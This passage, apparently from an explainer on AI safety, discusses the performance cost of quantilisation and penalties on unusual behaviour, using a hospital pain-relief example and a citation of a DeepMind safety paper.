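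All these limits prevent some real relief. In the five-option example, a program that could measure the true benefit would always choose C and achieve 0.90. The best version of quantilisation would achieve 0.79, and a cautious hospital that chose from the top half of ordinary actions would achieve only 0.62. A penalty for unusual behaviour would also discourage the use of a new painkiller that worked better than anything the staff had tried.

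Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting the amount of optimisation in AI systems generally would carry a "significant performance cost" and would probably not be cost-effective. When the aim is to reduce suffering, the loss depends partly on how good ordinary care already is, so a field hospital without morphine would probably lose more from limiting optimisation than a good hospice would.
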